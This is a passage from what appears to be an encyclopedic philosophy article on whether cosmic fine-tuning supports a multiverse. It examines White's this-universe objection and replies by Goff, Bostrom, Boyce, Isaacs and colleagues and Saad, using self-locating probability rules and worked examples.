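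Goff objects to the reply that a bubble's constants alone determine which universe it is, because two bubbles with the same constants in different places would then be a single universe, and one thing cannot have two locations. One could also reply that both the region and the constants are essential to a universe's identity. On this view, the region gave rise to a new object occupying the same space, rather than becoming our universe. Goff thinks it far more natural to say that the region became our universe, as an embryo becomes an adult, and he sees no reason to add the extra object except to avoid White's objection.

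When Neil Manson surveyed cosmologists in 2020, those who took a position were more inclined to accept than to deny that our universe could have had different constants. But many of them found phrases such as "this very universe" obscure.

Goff's argument is a good reply to Holder, at least for this kind of multiverse. Now suppose that the region that became our universe exists both in a version of the theory where the constants vary between bubbles and in one where they are the same everywhere. This avoids one objection to White, because the region exists whether or not the constants vary. If a single random draw fixed the shared constants, the region had the same 1/n chance of receiving T₁ in either version. The fact that it permits life is therefore no evidence that the constants vary.

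But this argument is about what makes a universe the one it is, and it leaves open what makes a person who they are. Someone could accept all of it and still agree with Bradley that we might have come into existence in a different bubble.

### Existing in α

In *On Essentialist and Anti-Essentialist Replies to the This-Universe Objection*, Boyce argues that White's conclusion holds regardless of what is essential to universes or to people. He assumes from the start that α exists. If α could not have had different constants, then given that it exists, it was certain to permit life, and M cannot raise a probability that is already 1.

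To deal with people, Boyce compares each possible person to a marble in an urn and each inhabited universe to a draw. Suppose that the urn holds ten marbles, one of which is you, and that α is the third draw. If someone puts each marble back after drawing it, the chance that your marble comes out third is 1/10, however many draws there are. If the marbles stay out, yours has to remain in the urn for two draws and then come out from among the eight that are left. The chance of this is

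9/10 × 8/9 × 1/8 = 1/10,

and it makes no difference how many more draws follow. Extra draws do make it more likely that your marble comes out at some point. Boyce can therefore grant that M makes your existence more likely while denying that it makes your existence *in α* more likely. For this reason he rejects Michael Huemer's claim that fine-tuning supports M if and only if we had some chance of existing in other universes.

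Boyce's calculation assumes that the third draw takes place no matter how many other draws there are, just as White assumes that α exists whether or not M is true. Kai Draper, Paul Draper and Joel Pust defended this starting point in 2007, saying that the question is whether α's fitness for life confirms M, not whether α's existence does. Ruyant rejects the assumption and thinks the necessity of origins, even if true, would not be enough to justify it. We can call a universe "this one" only if we find ourselves in a universe at all, and the probability that we do may depend on whether M is true.

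## What does "this universe permits life" add to "some universe does"?

On White's figures, learning that some universe permits life strongly supports M, but then learning that this universe is α removes all of that support. In *Fine-Tuning in Cosmology*, Bostrom argues that this can't be right, because we know nothing about α that would give the second piece of information such an effect.

### Why should α count for less?

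Suppose you know only that some universe permits life, and then ask which one. If the answer "α" lowers the probability of M, some other answer has to raise it. We have no reason to distinguish among the other universes, so White seems committed to saying that M would have had more support if any of them had permitted life instead of α. Bostrom finds this hard to believe. We live in α, but we could only have found ourselves in a universe that permits life, so he sees no coincidence that could make α special.

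We should expect the asymmetry, however, if α exists whether or not M is true and the other universes exist only if M is true. Suppose it is equally likely at first that α is the only universe and that there is also a second, β. Each universe has a 10 per cent chance of permitting life. The chance that some universe permits life is 0.1 if α is alone and 0.19 if there are two, so E′ raises the probability of two universes from 50 to about 66 per cent. Learning that α permits life brings it back to 50. Learning that β permits life would raise it to 100, because β exists only if there are two universes.

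Suppose that α is no longer guaranteed to exist and that, if there is only one universe, a coin toss decides whether it is α or β. The chance that α exists and permits life is then 0.05 with one universe and 0.1 with two, so learning that α permits life makes two universes about 67 per cent probable. Learning that β permits life has the same effect, as Bostrom thinks it should. His argument therefore shows how much White's conclusion depends on assuming that α exists but not that β does, though it doesn't reveal a mistake in White's arithmetic.

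### Can one universe be evidence about another?

Bostrom also doubts White's premise that universes are like independent rolls of a die. In the physicist Lee Smolin's speculative theory, black holes produce new universes whose constants differ only slightly from those of the universe they came from. In inflationary models, universes arise from a shared background, so the constants of one may carry information about the process that produced the others.

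Boyce accepts that fine-tuning could support a theory like Smolin's. The constants that permit life overlap with those that produce many black holes, so a universe that permits life probably has many relatives. But this support depends on universes inheriting their constants, whereas the this-universe objection concerns multiverses whose constants vary by chance. In those multiverses, only an observation selection effect is supposed to connect the other universes with what we see.

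According to Bostrom, even universes with no causal connection can be evidence about each other. He imagines three equally likely worlds, each containing one big universe and one small one. The big universe is different in each world, but the second and third worlds have the same small universe. If you learn that you are in that small universe, you can rule out the first world and its big universe. So the physical independence of universes isn't enough to show that White's probabilities are the rational ones.

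E′ could support M even if universes carried no information about one another, although Bostrom also claims that it could not. The throws in Hacking's casino are independent, but the woman in the corridor still learns something about how many throws there were when she hears that there was a double six.

### The angel's messenger

To work out what our evidence does support, Bostrom asks you to imagine that you are an angel. God has created either one universe or many, and you think the two are equally likely. A messenger then reports that α exists. If he set out to discover whether God had made α, his report is evidence for many universes, because α is more likely to exist if God made many universes than if he made one. If he set out to visit any universe and it happened to be α, his report is not evidence for many universes, because he would have found some universe to report either way.

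We can't observe a universe without observers, so in Bostrom's third case the messenger looks for a universe that has observers, and finds α. In case 3a, you know that God had decided to make at least one inhabited universe. The messenger was then certain to find one, so you learn nothing from his report about how many universes there are. In case 3b, God made no such decision, and each universe had only a small chance of being inhabited. The messenger was then more likely to succeed if there were many universes, so his report supports M.

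α is more likely to exist if M is true in both 3a and 3b, so this can't be the whole reason why the report supports M in 3b. Bostrom's explanation is that two effects cancel out. The more inhabited universes there are, the more likely it is that α is one of them, but the less likely it is that the messenger reports α and not another. What remains is evidence that at least one universe is inhabited. This favours a large multiverse over a single universe that would probably have been lifeless, but it doesn't favour a trillion inhabited universes over ten.

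White can accept all of this about the angel. The angel searches every universe, so he would have reported life wherever it arose. White denies that we have any similar connection to other universes. If the angel had been under orders to wait at α, which God was going to make in any case, his report of life there would not have been evidence of other universes.

### α's existence as evidence

Bradley agrees with Holder that more universes make α more likely to exist, because he thinks a universe's properties make it α. If each universe has a one-in-a-trillion chance of being α, then α is about a thousand times as likely to exist with a thousand universes as with one.

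Draper, Draper and Pust reply that this is no argument from fine-tuning. It resembles a cosmological argument for God, which starts from the fact that there is a universe at all. Boyce expresses the reply as an equation:

P(α permits life | M and α exists) = P(α permits life | α exists).

If this holds, α's existence may support M, but α's fitness for life adds no further support. Boyce gives an extreme example in which universes follow one another in a series and each has its position essentially. If α is the 137th, its existence guarantees that there are at least 137 universes, whatever its constants are.

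Bostrom's universe of chaotic light supports this reply, since its existence would be as good evidence for M as α's existence is. But the reply also narrows White's conclusion. If α's existence multiplies the odds on M by a thousand and its fitness for life doesn't change them further, someone who considers all the evidence should still be far more confident of M than she was at the start.

### Why White gave up the name

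The reply depends on whether we can take α's existence for granted without also assuming that it permits life. This is awkward, because White introduced α as a name for our universe, and we could not have named a universe unless one permitted life. When White dropped the name in 2003, he wrote that it raised difficulties in which he "would rather not get entangled".

Isaacs and colleagues explain the difficulty with labels. Suppose there is either one universe, stamped "Universe One" on the outside, or two, stamped "Universe One" and "Universe Two". Each has a one in ten chance of containing life. Roger lives in Universe One but can't see the stamp, and he says, "Let α be my universe." His α is Universe One, which had a one in ten chance of containing life. But he doesn't know that α is Universe One, so it doesn't follow that he should start with a probability of one in ten for "α contains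 life".

The danger is clearer with a name defined to refer to Universe One if that universe contains life or is the only one, and to Universe Two otherwise. The name may in fact refer to Universe One. But if there are two universes, the universe with this name contains life whenever either of them does, and the probability of that is 0.19. Nobody defined "α" this way, but Roger could only introduce it from a universe that contains life, and it is unclear what the name would refer to if no universe did.

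### Three rules for self-locating evidence

The statement "I am in a universe that permits life" doesn't name the universe. It is self-locating evidence, meaning evidence about one's own place in the world. Philosophers disagree about how to reason from such evidence, and Isaacs and colleagues compare three rules.

They illustrate the rules with three equally likely worlds. World 1 contains one person, in a black room. World 2 contains one person, in a white room. World 3 contains two people in black rooms and one in a white room. You find yourself in a black room, which rules out World 2.

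- Compartmentalized conditionalization treats your evidence as the general fact that *someone* is in a black room. This is true in Worlds 1 and 3, so each has a probability of 1/2.
- Self-indication treats your existence as favouring worlds with more observers, and so weights each world by the number of people who share your evidence. World 3 has two such people and World 1 has one, so World 3 has a probability of 2/3.
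- Self-sampling tells you to reason as if you were a random member of the observers who actually exist, and so weights each world by the proportion of its people who share your evidence. The proportion is 1 in World 1 and 2/3 in World 3, so World 3 has a probability of 2/5.

Now compare one universe with two, starting with a probability of 1/2 for each. Let b be the chance that a universe permits life, and suppose that every universe that does contains one observer. All observers share the evidence that they are in a universe that permits life, so for self-sampling it matters only whether there are any observers at all. The chance of this is b with one universe and 1 − (1 − b)², or 2b − b², with two. Hence

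P(two universes) = (2b − b²) / (b + 2b − b²) = (2 − b) / (3 − b).

Self-indication weights each hypothesis by its expected number of observers, which is b with one universe and 2b with two. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, the probability of two universes rises to 2b/3b, or 2/3, whatever b is, whereas White leaves it at 1/2.

| Chance of life in each universe (b) | White | Self-sampling | Self-indication |
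|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 1/10 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Self-sampling gives the figures that E′ alone supports. Under that rule, knowing that your own universe permits life adds nothing in this simple case to knowing that some universe does. Compartmentalized conditionalization gives the same figures here.

The constant figure for self-indication confirms White's 2003 point that this kind of support doesn't come from fine-tuning. But White also thought that stricter fine-tuning would weaken the support, and Isaacs and colleagues correct him. Making life rarer reduces the expected number of observers by the same proportion whether there is one universe or two, so the ratio stays the same.

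### The price of detailed evidence

Each rule has consequences that are hard to accept. Suppose a coin toss decides whether one or two of three people see a red light, and the rest see green. If you see red, you should think it twice as likely that two people saw red as that only one did. But compartmentalized conditionalization uses only the fact that someone sees red, which was certain either way, so on that rule you learn nothing about the coin.

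A more general problem concerns ordinary experience. Jorge Luis Borges imagined a library of all possible 410-page books in a certain format, of which there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰⁰. Suppose that there is either one universe or 10¹⁰⁰, and that you initially give the multiverse a one-in-a-million chance. You then read one of the many books that look like random letters. It is extremely unlikely that anyone anywhere would read exactly this text, but nearly 10¹⁰⁰ times more likely with 10¹⁰⁰ universes than with one. The fact that someone reads it therefore gives the multiverse a probability that begins with 94 nines.

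A history of the Napoleonic wars or a sufficiently detailed description of a sandwich would do almost as well. Such facts can't count against a multiverse, because they only concern what exists somewhere. You can learn by looking around that there are brown horses, but not that no universe contains blue ones.

Under compartmentalized conditionalization, all this support counts. Self-indication multiplies the odds on the multiverse by 10¹⁰⁰ whatever you read, even if you read nothing. Self-sampling avoids the problem because more universes bring more readers of your book and of other books, so the expected proportion of readers with your book stays the same.

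But self-sampling leads to the doomsday argument. Suppose a device has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity in 2200, and that otherwise we will spread beyond the galaxy and last a billion years. You would be a far more typical human if the device went off, so self-sampling implies that you should be nearly certain it will. The rule also requires deciding who counts as an observer, and it isn't clear whether ants or supercomputers do.

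### Could a better rule agree with White?

Two theorems by Isaacs and colleagues make it difficult to avoid these problems with a new rule on which fine-tuning doesn't support M. According to the first, our evidence favours n universes over one for every n between 1 and 1/b, where b is the chance that a given universe permits life. If that chance is one in a million, the theorem covers every multiverse with fewer than a million universes.

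To prove this for two universes, suppose b is 1/10. The chance that exactly one universe is inhabited is then 0.1 if there is one universe and 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.18, if there are two. Given that exactly one is inhabited, we can't tell from our evidence whether there is also an empty one, because the inhabitants would have the same evidence either way. The odds on two universes therefore rise by a factor of at least 1.8.

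The second theorem covers multiverses of any size, but it needs the further assumption that our evidence would not favour a single universe if every universe were inhabited. Self-sampling can violate this assumption, as when our universe has surprisingly few inhabitants. But Hacking and White have every reason to accept it. If one double six is no evidence of many rolls, it is surely no evidence of a single roll when every roll comes up double six.

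Both theorems assume that universes are independent and that a universe's chance of having life is the same whether or not other universes exist. Isaacs and colleagues admit that this is unrealistic. For example, a God who insisted on at least one inhabited universe would make a lone universe more likely to have life than any given universe in a large multiverse. The theorems also assume that our evidence depends only on what is in our own universe, and that a rule treats two worlds alike if their inhabited universes match.

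White's answer conflicts with the last of these assumptions. Half of the 0.18 in the proof is the chance that β is inhabited and α is empty, and White would say that β's inhabitants are other people. Without that case, the chance falls to 0.09, compared with 0.1 for a single universe. So White has to hold that it matters *which* universe is inhabited, even when two worlds are otherwise exactly alike.

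### Boyce's defence

Boyce defends this position in *Fine Tuning Indexical Evidence*, an undated manuscript that cites work from 2023. Boyce argues that "I exist in a fine-tuned universe" combines several pieces of evidence, including "this universe exists", and that we have to separate them to see what fine-tuning contributes.

In his model, a separate coin toss determines whether each of two rooms exists. Una sleeps in Room 1 if it exists, and Dua in Room 2. Someone rolls a pair of dice for each sleeper and wakes her only on a double six. Jane is one of the two, and wakes without knowing which one she is.

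Words such as "I" and "this room" would refer to different things depending on who woke and when. Boyce therefore calculates the probability of a statement separately for each possible speaker and occasion, then averages the results to get what he calls an indexical probability. At first, the probability that both rooms exist is 1/4. Given "this room exists", it rises to 1/2, because only the other room's coin is still in doubt. Adding "I am awake in this room" leaves it at 1/2, so the lucky roll is no further evidence for a second room.

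Boyce can also handle rigged names. Suppose two rooms each have a light that comes on if that room's coin lands heads, and "Alpha" refers to Room 1 if it is lit and otherwise to Room 2. Alpha is lit in three of the four equally likely cases, but his average gives 1/2. He replies that a reasoner also knows "I am in this context", meaning the situation in which she is thinking, and that adding this knowledge gives the correct answer, 3/4. When he adds it to Jane's evidence, the probability of two rooms remains 1/2.

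That result depends on giving every context equal weight, which amounts to self-indication, under which fine-tuning makes no difference anyway. Boyce claims only to have found one plausible method that vindicates the objection. Under self-sampling, which he also tries, the probability of two rooms given Jane's full evidence is 71/143, or about 0.497. If the sleepers were certain to wake, it would be 1/3. He concludes that fine-tuning can at most weaken the evidence that being in one particular context provides against a multiverse.

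But 1/3 is also the probability of two rooms given only that some room exists. For someone who starts there and uses self-sampling, the need for a double six raises the probability from 1/3 to 0.497, which is the kind of support that Isaacs and colleagues attribute to fine-tuning. Boyce would agree with them on 0.497, but they would compare it with 1/3, while he compares it with 1/2 because he has already taken into account that this room exists.

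Boyce (2025) extends the defence to his opponents' analogies in *Fine-Tuning is Not Evidence for a Multiverse*, a physics conference talk. He argues that in these cases the evidence for many trials is that the observed trial took place at all, and that its improbable result is irrelevant. McGrath's sleeper is a difficult case for him, because her inference depends on double sixes being rare, unless she already takes for granted that the roll she sees took place.

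Saad argues in *Fine-Tuning Should Make Us More Confident that Other Universes Exist* that we can gain some support for M without settling the dispute. Suppose one coin toss decides whether one or two people roll dice. Another decides whether you wake only if your own roller gets a double six, as in White's story, or if anyone does, as in McGrath's. The chance that you wake is about 2.8 per cent with one roller and 4.1 per cent with two, so waking raises the probability of two rollers from 50 to about 60 per cent. Saad thinks that anyone unsure whether White is right should likewise take fine-tuning as some evidence for M.

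This reasoning depends on fine-tuning being neutral if White is right. Boyce and Swenson argue in *The Fine-Tuning Argument Against the Multiverse* that if his objection succeeds, fine-tuning instead tends to favour a single universe. If they are right, someone unsure about the objection also has to consider how strongly fine-tuning would count against M if the objection were sound.
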